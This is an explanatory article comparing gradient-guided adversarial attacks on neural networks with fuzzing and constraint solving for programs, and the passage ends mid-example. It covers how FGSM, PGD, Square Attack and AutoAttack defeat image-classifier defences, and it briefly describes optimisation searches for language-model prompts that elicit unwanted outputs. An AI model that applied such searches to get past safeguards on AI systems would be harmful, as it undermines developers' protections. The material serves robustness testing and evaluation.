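# Gradient-guided search for failures in neural networks compared with fuzzing and constraint solving in programs

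## What a search for failing inputs is

A search for failing inputs is an attempt to find an input that makes a system fail, such as a file that crashes a document viewer, a photograph that an image classifier mislabels, or a sentence that gets a chatbot to give a reply its developers tried to prevent. Most software works on most inputs, and testers seldom know in advance which ones will make it fail. One method for searching ordinary programs is fuzzing, which dates from the early 1990s. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes it as running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, including some that its developer never expected. Researchers also search for failures in neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules written by a programmer. They usually call such a search an adversarial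 attack.

Both searches have the same form. There is a set X of possible inputs, a number F(x) that measures how good an input x is for the searcher's purpose, and a budget of N trials, where a trial is one run of the program or network on one input:

maximise F(x) over all x in X, using at most N trials.

A search for failing inputs can be written as a problem of maximizing an objective. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) defines the objective of fuzzing as triggering as many bugs as possible with a fixed number of test inputs. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to language models. It searches for a prompt and an output that together score high on some unwanted behaviour, on condition that the model produces that output from that prompt.

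Counting trials is standard practice in the mathematics of optimisation. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) traces it to A. S. Nemirovski and D. B. Yudin. In their model, a method submits points to an "oracle", which returns the function's value at each point, either alone or with its gradient (the rates at which the function changes). Effort is measured by the number of queries, regardless of how much work each one takes.

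### Branches, edges and crashes

A branch is a place in a program where the next instruction depends on a condition, such as whether the first byte of a file equals 80. Programmers call the straight stretches of code between branches basic blocks. *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023) treats a program as a graph whose nodes are basic blocks and whose edges are passages from one block to another. The edge coverage of an input is the set of edges the program takes while processing it.

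Edge coverage records which edges, or transitions between blocks of code, a run takes, so it captures information that a list of visited blocks would miss. The documentation of the LLVM compiler project gives the example of a function that receives a memory address and writes a zero there unless the address is null. Block A tests the address, B writes the zero, and C is the end. A run with a valid address passes through all three blocks but never takes the edge from A straight to C. Fuzzers measure edge coverage by adding a few instructions at each branch point when the program is compiled. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the code that this fuzzer adds also keeps a coarse count of how often the program takes each edge.

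A crash is a forced stop, typically because the program accessed memory it was not allowed to access. *CAROL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual faults in programs that read files: reading or writing outside a buffer, following a pointer that the file left null, using memory that is uninitialised or already free, and using an unchecked number from the file as an index, a divisor or an amount of memory to reserve. Crashes are convenient for a fuzzer because it can detect them without information about what the program is meant to do. Manès and colleagues call the component that makes this check a bug oracle. Early fuzzers checked only for crashes, but a bug oracle can test any security rule whose violation can be observed during a run.

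### Weights, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of further parameters (the biases), and applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and these scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Computing the network's output from an input once is called a forward pass.

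The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's output is from a specified output. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the specified label. A probability of 0.9 then gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In training, developers adjust the weights to lower the loss. A search for failures keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, either to raise the loss on the right answer or to lower the loss on a chosen wrong one.

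To do so it helps to know which changes matter. The gradient of F at x is the list of rates at which F changes as each coordinate of x changes, and for a small change d

F(x + d) ≈ F(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ,

where g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the gradient. If g₁ is 0.3 and g₂ is −2, then raising the first coordinate by 0.01 lifts the objective by about 0.003, while lowering the second by the same amount lifts it by about 0.02.

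Someone who can only run the network could estimate the gradient by changing each of the n input coordinates slightly in turn, which takes n + 1 forward passes. For Inception v3, an image classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked, the input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 coordinates, so one estimate would take 268,204 passes. Someone who has the weights can instead use a backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing the whole gradient this way takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much, however many coordinates there are. The backward pass also requires more memory because it needs intermediate results from the forward pass.

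The ReLU, however, has a kink at zero, and Gasnikov and colleagues point out that at such kinks the chain rule can return a list of numbers that is not a gradient even in a generalised sense. Backward passes also work outside networks, for any program that builds its result out of differentiable steps. Most ordinary programs differ from these in how they respond to small changes in their input. A test for whether a byte equals 80 returns the same result at 81 as at 200, so its rate of change is zero there, but the result jumps at 80.

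### Tokens and one-hot codes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Jones and colleagues generate the model's completion of a prompt by repeatedly taking the most probable next token.

Tokens have no natural numerical order, so the network needs a code for them. The one-hot code of a token is a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a 1 in that token's place. Multiplying this code by a table of weights picks out the token's embedding, a shorter list of numbers on which the remaining layers operate. A backward pass can compute a gradient for the one-hot code, but following that gradient can lead to a code with 0.7 at one token and 0.3 at another. Such a code corresponds to no text, so the searcher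 has to convert it back to real tokens. Images have a milder form of this difficulty. A pixel value must be a whole number from 0 to 255, but Carlini and Wagner treat it as continuous and round at the end, which degrades the result slightly.

### Three levels of access

The tools a searcher can use depend on how much access they have to the system. Manès and colleagues sort fuzzers into three groups. Black-box fuzzers observe only inputs and outputs, grey-box fuzzers also get partial information about each run, such as coverage, and white-box fuzzers analyse the program's internals. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) uses the same groups and equates white-box fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and analyses the conditions the program imposes on it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) apply the terms to AI systems in *Black-Box Access is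 Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | In a program | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs, including crashes | Outputs |
| Grey-box | Also some feedback from each run, such as edge coverage | Also some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible outputs |
| White-box | The code, and so the condition at every branch | Weights, internal activations and gradients |

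The two cases in the bottom row differ in how much work remains once a searcher has full access. Full access to a network gives a gradient after one backward pass, but full access to a program gives text that a tool must still analyze, often with a lot of computation. Manès and colleagues note that white-box fuzzing typically has a much higher overhead than black-box fuzzing, and that grey-box fuzzers use approximate information so they can run faster and try more inputs. A searcher with full access to a program may therefore choose to use only part of it.

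### The size of the input spaces

Testing every possible input is infeasible in both fields. A file of m bytes can take 256^m forms, which is about 10^2408 for 1,000 bytes. A prompt of L tokens from a vocabulary of V can take V^L forms, which is about 10^94 for 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible inputs to Inception v3 has about 646,000 digits. A fuzzer that did ten thousand runs a second would complete fewer than a billion in a day.

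A large input space is easy to search if failing inputs are common. If a fraction p of all inputs fail, random sampling needs 1/p trials on average to find one, whatever the size of the space. But p is often tiny. She et al. describe vulnerabilities as sparse and erratically distributed across a program, and Jones et al. say much the same of the prompts that produce a given unwanted behaviour.

### Why searches use a substitute objective

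The obvious objective is an indicator function, where F(x) is 1 if x triggers a failure and 0 if it does not. It measures exactly what the searcher cares about but gives almost no guidance. Suppose a program crashes only when four particular bytes of its input have four particular values. There are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. An input with three of the four bytes right scores 0, the same as an input with none right, so each failed trial rules out one combination and gives no hint about the rest. Trying the combinations in any order without repeats takes about 2.1 billion trials on average. Dongdong She and colleagues describe such a function as having flat plateaus and a few very sharp transitions. A classifier's label similarly stays the same over a whole region of images and then switches.

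Fuzzers reward inputs that cover new edges, as a substitute for rewarding bugs. She and colleagues define this reward as the number of edges an input covers that no earlier input covered, which is easier to raise because far more inputs reach new code than trigger bugs. In *FOX* (2024), the goal is to maximize accumulated coverage over a limited number of stages, with the fuzzer learning what an input covers only after running it. The reward for new edges depends on which inputs have already been run, so an input that scores well the first time scores zero if the fuzzer runs it again. Liu and colleagues measured this reward on nine test programs, with several fuzzers sharing their finds. It declined over the campaign in 96.7% of 1,841 cases, each case being one fuzzer in one campaign.

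Coverage is also only loosely related to finding bugs. A program cannot crash at a line it never executes, as *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) observes, but executing the line may not be enough to cause the crash. A line that divides 100 by n − 7 runs for every n but crashes only when n is 7, so a fuzzer can cover it on the first trial and never trigger the bug. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* finds no fundamental reason why more coverage should mean more bugs found, warns that the correlation may be weak, and recommends judging fuzzers primarily by the bugs they find. Liu and colleagues follow this advice, using coverage to guide the search and distinct bugs to evaluate the finished campaign.

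For networks, the usual substitute is a loss, which can be tied much more closely to the failure than edge coverage is. Carlini and Wagner look for functions f that are zero or negative exactly when the network assigns the wrong label they want. One of them takes the highest logit among the other classes, subtracts the logit of the wanted class, and replaces a negative result with zero. As f falls, the image approaches the failure, and when f reaches zero, the failure has happened. For text, Jones and colleagues want the model's completion to equal a chosen output, and they replace this yes-or-no test with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that output. If that probability is above one half, every token of the output must have been the most probable at its step, so the completion is certain to match, a guarantee that edge coverage can't give. In practice, they often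 got a match at much lower probabilities.

A smooth substitute can still work poorly. Carlini and Wagner tried seven substitute functions on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. When they aimed for the wrong label that was hardest to reach, the search succeeded on every image with four of the functions, but on as few as 17% with another. This is partly because a function can have a gradient everywhere and still be almost flat where the search begins. One of the seven had an average gradient of about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) around the original image, compared with one half (2⁻¹) at the nearest failure.

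The searcher also has to decide what counts as a failure. Unlike a crash, a harmful or absurd reply takes interpretation to identify, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to write an objective that captures the behaviour one has in mind. A language model may produce exactly the specified output without doing what the searcher was worried about.

### The argument for an advantage in networks

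These definitions make it possible to state precisely a common view, that gradients make failures easier to find in networks than in programs:

1. A network gives a cheap direction of improvement at every input.
2. That direction leads to real failures.
3. Programs offer nothing comparable.
4. So white-box search needs fewer trials in networks than in programs.

Casper and colleagues judge gradient-based attacks on vision systems far more effective than unguided black-box search. They note that some black-box attacks only estimate, over many queries, a gradient that white-box access would supply directly. Dongdong She and colleagues report that gradient methods get stuck on the discontinuities and plateaus in programs.

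Each premise has a weak point. It is well established that the backward pass takes little computation, but the gradient it produces can be close to zero or misleading, as the digit experiments showed. Following the gradient is least certain to reach a real failure in text, where the search must return to whole tokens. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this discreteness makes gradient attacks on language models harder and that some black-box methods are competitive there. The claim that programs offer nothing comparable to a gradient may also be too strong. A test for whether a byte equals 80 gives the same result for every other value, but a tool could measure the difference between the byte and 80 and reduce it.

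The conclusion is about the number of trials, and a trial can be a very short run of a small file parser or an expensive query to a large language model, so fewer trials need not mean less time or money. Something other than the gradient could also explain a low count in networks. If failing inputs lie close to almost every ordinary input of a network, random changes to inputs may soon produce a failure too. Only a comparison on the same network, with and without the gradient, can distinguish between the two explanations.

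## Gradient attacks on images and other continuous inputs

Images suit gradient-guided search because a pixel can change by a small amount and still be a valid pixel. The same is true of other inputs made of continuous measurements, such as sound. Researchers have also attacked the same image classifiers with and without the gradient, which makes it possible to measure how much the gradient helps.

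An attacker usually looks for an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to make the network's output wrong. The attacker sets a limit ε on the size of the change. In the most common version, each pixel value can change by at most ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε is typically 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

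### Why one backward pass is enough

A searcher without the weights can estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing one of the n input coordinates at a time, which takes n + 1 forward passes. The estimate is inexact because, as Gasnikov and colleagues note, a very small change increases the rounding error and a large one increases the approximation error. *ZOO* (2017) measures the objective on both sides of each coordinate's current value, so a full gradient takes 2n evaluations. For Inception v3, *GenAttack* (2018) gives this as 536,406 queries per search step.

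The backward pass avoids this extra computation by working from the output back to the input. Suppose the objective is F = (x₁x₂ + x₃)² and the input is (2, 3, 1). The forward pass computes x₁x₂ = 6, then 6 + 1 = 7, then 7² = 49, and stores these values. The backward pass starts at the last operation, the square, which rises at a rate of 2 × 7 = 14 per unit of the sum. The rates for x₃ and the product x₁x₂ are therefore both 14. The product rises by 3 per unit of x₁ and by 2 per unit of x₂, so the rate is 14 × 3 = 42 for x₁ and 14 × 2 = 28 for x₂.

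All three coordinates share the factor 14, and the backward pass computed it only once. A network is a much longer list of such operations, but the backward pass still visits each one once and does a small, fixed amount of work there. The total work therefore grows with the number of operations and doesn't have to be repeated for each coordinate. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) estimates that a full gradient often takes about four to five times as much computation as the function. Applying the chain rule from input to output instead would follow one coordinate at a time and take on the order of n passes.

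### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient attack follows directly from the linear approximation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, asked which change d, with no coordinate moving by more than ε, most increases the sum

g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ.

Each term is largest when dᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit allows. The best change is therefore

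dᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ),

and it raises the approximate objective by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The method ignores the size of each rate, because under this limit every coordinate should move as far as it can. (NEUZZ later borrowed the gradient's sign to decide which way to change the bytes of a program's input.)

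A linear score shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose an input has n = 10,000 coordinates, each with a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, and each coordinate changes by 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each coordinate adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and the score rises by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and their sum has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, so a random pattern typically moves the score about a hundredth as much. The ratio between the aligned change and this standard deviation is √n, so it grows with the number of coordinates. For an Inception v3 input, which has 268,203 coordinates, it would be about 518.

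Trying more random patterns hardly helps. In the same example, the gradient raises the score by 2, while fewer than one in three million random patterns would raise it by at least 0.1.

Real classifiers proved very vulnerable to this attack. Goodfellow and colleagues first tried it on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the linear approximation of the score is exact. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of 0.25 per pixel would be large in a photograph, but people can still read the digits because the images are almost purely black and white. A non-linear network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers also changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave a photograph by moving each value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image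 can record.

They also trained the digit network on FGSM images, which reduced its error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained a network on images in which each pixel was randomly moved up or down by ε, and its error rate on FGSM images was still 86.2%. Random noise of the same size evidently exposed the network to few of the changes that cause the most errors.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by dividing the line between an image and its altered version into segments on which the network is exactly linear. The line crossed many segments, and lines in FGSM directions crossed significantly more than lines in random directions. The gradient at the original image can therefore point in a useful direction without being accurate all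 the way to the altered image, which is a reason to recompute it along the way.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the repeated version of the method, projected gradient descent or PGD. It works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient of the loss at the current image.
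3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Bring back to the limit any value that is now more than ε from the original, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the budget runs out, then restart from another random point if needed.

Step 4 is the projection. If a pixel starts at 0.50 with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, four upward steps would take it to 0.54, but the projection limits it to 0.53. The search is called "descent" because it is treated as lowering the negative of the loss.

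A search that only moves uphill can get stuck on a minor peak. To see how serious this was, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on the loss gradient would find much higher peaks, though they acknowledged that isolated higher ones might exist.

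They then used the attack to make networks harder to fool, a method called adversarial training. Each training step first runs PGD on the images and then adjusts the weights to label the altered images correctly. Under the strongest attack they tried, their CIFAR-10 network still labeled 46% of test images correctly, and their network for MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, more than 89%. This share is called robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

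The Carlini-Wagner attack poses the problem differently. It minimises

(size of the change) + c · f(changed image),

where f is a function such as the logit difference in the previous section, which reaches zero when the network gives the wanted wrong label. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. As *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains, the attack uses the logits and ignores the softmax probabilities, in order to defeat a defence called defensive distillation.

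### When the gradient misleads

Defensive distillation is a training method that makes a network's logits very large. Suppose a network with two classes has a logit of 2 for the right class and 0 for the wrong one, so the right class has a probability of about 0.88. Multiplying the network's logits by 100 doesn't change its label for any image, but it reduces the probability of the wrong class in this example to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the right class's probability, then becomes zero for every pixel. An attack that follows this gradient never changes the image, although the network still fails on the same inputs as before.

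Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the inputs to the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made the network give the wrong label they had chosen on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

A gradient is masked when it is missing, noisy or misleading even though failing inputs exist nearby. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, using a different technique to get around each kind of masking.

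Some defences preprocess the input with a step that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with the results of a series of comparisons, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually changes none of these digits. Athalye and colleagues ran the real comparisons in the forward pass but replaced them with a gradual ramp in the backward pass. This reduced accuracy under attack to 0%, from the 50% that the defence's inventors had reported with the same limit on the change. Using the ramp in both passes was many times less effective. Apparently the search needed the network's true output, but an approximate direction was enough.

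The thermometer code consists of comparisons much like those at a program's branches. But a program may lack two advantages present here: the comparisons feed into a network that has a gradient, and the errors in the approximate direction can average out over many steps.

Other defences made the gradient noisy by adding randomness. One randomly resized each image and added a random border before classifying it. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

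A third group of defences cleaned the image through a long chain of computation, which could make the gradient vanish or grow without bound. An attacker can avoid this by searching over a different set of variables that produces only images the cleaning step leaves unchanged. Defense-GAN, a defence of this type, was the only one of the masked-gradient defences that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. Both defences without masked gradients used adversarial training, and the attacks could not push their accuracy below what their inventors had claimed.

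### Random search without a gradient

A gradient may be masked if an attack that doesn't use it does better than one that follows it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the scores that a classifier gives each class. It first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, shifting each colour channel in a stripe up or down by ε at random. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the shift within it to +ε or −ε for each colour channel, and runs the network. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the others has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

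The team tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Network | Attacks that failed | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16-BN | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 query means the random stripes alone fooled VGG-16-BN on at least half of the images, so a gradient could not have reduced the number of queries for those images. Even on Inception v3, the whole attack took far fewer queries than estimating one gradient by finite differences would.

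Square Attack can achieve these counts, even though random changes achieved almost nothing in the √n example, because it keeps the changes that raise the score. Suppose a search in that example starts from a random pattern, reverses one coordinate at a time and keeps each reversal that raises the score. About half the reversals help, and each of these adds 0.0004, so the score rises by 0.1 after about 500 trials. Independent random patterns would need more than three million trials for the same rise.

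The square shape also helps. Image networks typically apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, so changing a whole patch in the same direction has more effect than changing scattered pixels. On ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 401 queries on average when they changed scattered pixels independently, but 73 when they shifted the colour of whole squares uniformly. General knowledge of how image networks work therefore supplied some of the information that a gradient would have provided.

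However, these three networks had no defences, and failing inputs lay close to almost every image. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a harder test, using both types of attack on networks built to resist them. Their gradient attack took 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels, and Square Attack was allowed 5,000 queries per image. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network labelled correctly.

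| Network | No attack | Gradient attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | 63.4 | 27.7 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.3 | 53.1 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 98.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 32.3 | 20.4 |

On the ImageNet network, the gradient attack fooled the classifier on more than twice as many images as random search did. This is good evidence that the gradient itself helps when failures are harder to find. On MNIST, random search did better, and Square Attack was the strongest single attack on all nine networks. One possible reason is that many of these networks were trained against gradient attacks, so their remaining weaknesses may be those that gradient attacks tend to miss.

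Gradient attacks sometimes find far fewer failures than gradient-free search. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Mądry's MNIST networks under a limit on the total size of the change, with no separate limit for each pixel. At one setting, the networks kept 36.0% accuracy against PGD with 100 random restarts, but only 2.4% against one run of Square Attack, a gradient-free method. Restarts can make up for a poor gradient, but many may be needed. On another MNIST defence, PGD reduced accuracy to 62.4% in a single run and to 4.1% with 10,000 restarts. Square Attack reduced it to 6.1% in one run of at most 20,000 queries.

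### Why AutoAttack combines both

Croce and Hein combined four attacks in a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each new network. Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which can be badly wrong for a given network. The new versions start with large steps. Whenever progress stalls, they halve the step size and return to the best point found so far.

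One of the two versions uses the standard loss, which fails when the logits are very large. The other uses the gap between the right class's logit and the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The divisor is slightly different when the attack targets a particular wrong label. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change this ratio, so large logits can't make the gradient vanish in the same way.

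The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The original version needs a separate gradient for every class, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack runs it against only nine wrong labels. The fourth is Square Attack. AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it.

The mixture is useful because each attack does badly on some networks. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best one on the same network, across 49 networks. In their worst cases, PGD with the standard loss trailed by 89 percentage points, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59. PGD with the new loss never trailed by 12 points or more, but it also missed failures that others found. On the network by Xiao and colleagues, the four attacks together reduced accuracy to 18.5%, lower than any of them alone, because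 they succeeded on different images.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 networks, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Many of those papers relied on a gradient attack alone and wrongly took its failure to find adversarial examples as evidence of robustness.

### How robust image classifiers are now

These attacks date from 2014 to 2020, but researchers still use them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that the search has converged, and the diversity of its attacks. The same paper cites a checklist that also calls for adaptive attacks,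 which a tester designs for a particular defence. AutoAttack can't replace these because its settings are fixed.

Testing with PGD alone still makes networks look more robust than they are. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Another, trained only on FGSM images, labelled 84.89% of unaltered images correctly but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The difference between PGD and AutoAttack is smaller for many stronger networks. For eleven of the ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

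Robustness has improved slowly. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's comparison had a robust accuracy of 59.5% at a limit of 8/255. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the best now reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images, so attacks still change a correct label to a wrong one for about 18 in every 100 test images. ImageNet networks have robust accuracies from 26% to 64% at the smaller limit of 4/255. *Position* (2025) calls progress slow even on such "toy" problems and attributes some of the delay to evaluations that lack rigour.

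Some images that AutoAttack counts as failures are not mistakes by the network. In a small experiment for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people gave the original label to only about 90% of the CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered. The attack had changed the rest so much that the original label no longer fit. If that estimate is right, a perfect classifier would also score about 90%, and most of the gap between 75% and 90% consists of errors that people would not make.

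## How fuzzers and constraint solvers explore a program

A searcher can use a network's gradient to decide how to change an input before running the network again. Most programs don't provide this guidance, so fuzzers instead record which code each input reaches, and constraint solvers calculate which input would reach a chosen piece of code.

### The AFL loop

American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, is a grey-box fuzzer written by Michal Zalewski. Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *AFL++*, describe its community-maintained successor, which combines AFL with later research. Both start from one or more seeds, which are existing inputs such as a small valid image file, and keep them in a queue. The loop then runs as follows:

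1. Pick a seed from the queue.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping a bit, adding a small number to a byte or deleting a block.
3. Run the program on the mutated input and record the edges it takes.
4. Compare them with the edges from all earlier runs.
5. Add the input to the queue if it did something new, and otherwise discard it.

If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to inspect.

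The record in step 3 is a table of 65,536 one-byte counters. The compiler gives each block of code a random number. When the program passes from one block to another, the added instructions combine the two numbers into a position in the table and increase the counter there. Two edges can share a position, and AFL then can't distinguish them. According to the AFL++ documentation, this affects about 3.5% of edges in a program with 5,000 branches and 30% in one with 50,000. Because the table is so small, the fuzzer can check it in microseconds.

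An input also counts as new if it moves the number of times the program takes an edge into a different range. The ranges are 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. Running a block twice instead of once therefore counts as new behaviour, but making 48 passes through a loop instead of 47 does not.

AFL first makes a fixed series of small changes to a seed, such as flipping each bit in turn and inserting numbers that often cause trouble, like the largest possible integer. It then applies several random mutations at once, in a stage called havoc. A further stage, splicing, joins parts of two seeds, but AFL++ turned it off by default in version 4.31c because research had found it counterproductive, according to the release notes.

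The queue typically grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. AFL spends most of its time on a subset, usually a fifth to a tenth of the queue, that covers every edge seen so far. It gives priority to small files that the program processes quickly.

AFL generally changes an input without working out how altering a particular byte will affect the program, then uses coverage to decide whether the change was useful and the new input is worth keeping. A gradient attack instead uses information about the network to choose the change. As a small exception, AFL can skip a region of a file for the rest of the fixed series if the program still takes the same path after that region is altered. This is a very coarse measure of sensitivity, which shows whether a byte matters but not which way to change it.

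The AFL++ documentation reports an experiment that measured the value of the rule for keeping inputs. The test program was GNU patch, which applies a list of changes (a diff) to a text file. The seed was a dummy text file that reached 163 edges.

| What the fuzzer kept | Edges reached | Input with the highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind fuzzing, long run) | 265 | First four bytes of a diff |
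| Inputs that reached new blocks | 1,130 | Almost valid diff |
| Inputs that reached new edges | 2,070 | Diff with one chunk |
| Inputs with new edges or new counts | 2,597 | Diff with four chunks |

Blind fuzzing added 102 edges to those the seed covered, while AFL's full rule added 2,434, about 24 times as many. The fuzzer also assembled a valid diff from a file that was nothing like one. In a second experiment, which started from a valid diff and used only the fixed series of mutations, the full rule added 1,323 edges and blind fuzzing added 692. The advantage may have been smaller because the better seed already contained much of what the fuzzer would otherwise have found through feedback, although the change in mutations could also explain part of the difference. Both experiments used only one program.

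Like Square Attack, AFL makes random changes and keeps the useful ones, but it keeps every input that does something new, whereas Square Attack improves a single image. AFL's documentation reports that evolving a single input to maximise coverage was not substantially better than blind fuzzing.

### A four-byte comparison

Coverage feedback doesn't help when a program tests several bytes in one comparison, as in the earlier example of a crash that needs four particular byte values. Every wrong combination takes the same edge, so coverage doesn't distinguish a near miss from any other wrong guess. Uniform random guessing, which can repeat combinations, takes about 4.3 billion runs on average, or about 25 days at 2,000 runs a second.

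One remedy is to rewrite the comparison. AFL++ includes laf-intel, a set of compiler transformations that, according to Fioraldi and colleagues, split comparisons of 16, 32 or 64 bits into chains of single-byte comparisons. The program then tests each byte only if the previous one is right. Each correct byte takes the program across a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps the input and can build on it. For a 32-bit comparison, trying every value of each byte takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 runs, or about half a second.

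That figure assumes that the fuzzer always changes the right byte. If it instead sets a random byte in a 1,000-byte file to a random value, it needs 256,000 runs on average for each test, and about a million for all four. At the same speed, this takes about eight and a half minutes if the fuzzer always continues from its latest success.

Splitting the comparison gives the fuzzer feedback for each byte it matches, so it no longer has to get all four right at once. The feedback still doesn't show whether a wrong byte is too high or too low. Laf-intel also needs the source code, and it can split a comparison of two strings only if one of them is known when the program is compiled.

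A fuzzer's progress also depends on how the program arranges its tests. Molnar's *Whitebox Fuzzing* gives an example that checks four input letters separately against "bad!", increases a counter for each match, and then tests the counter. Suppose the queue already has one input with the right first letter and another with the right second letter. Unless two matches are enough to change the result of the final test, an input with both letters right takes no new edge, so AFL would discard it even though it is closer to passing. If the tests were nested, that input would have reached new code.

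This loss is a deliberate part of AFL's design. If AFL kept an input for every new combination of edges, its queue could grow enormously, because a program has far more possible paths than edges.

### Copying compared values into the input

A program that checks part of its input against a fixed value already contains the value needed to pass the check. Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019) use this fact in *REDQUEEN*, a fuzzer that reads both sides of each comparison while the program runs. They observed that programs often compare input bytes either unchanged or after a simple conversion. If the value on one side of a comparison appears in the input, the fuzzer can replace it with the value on the other side.

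Their example is a program that reports a bug only if the first eight bytes of the input are "MAGICHDR". There are 256⁸ combinations of eight bytes, so random guessing at 2,000 runs a second would take about 290 million years on average. Redqueen handles it as follows:

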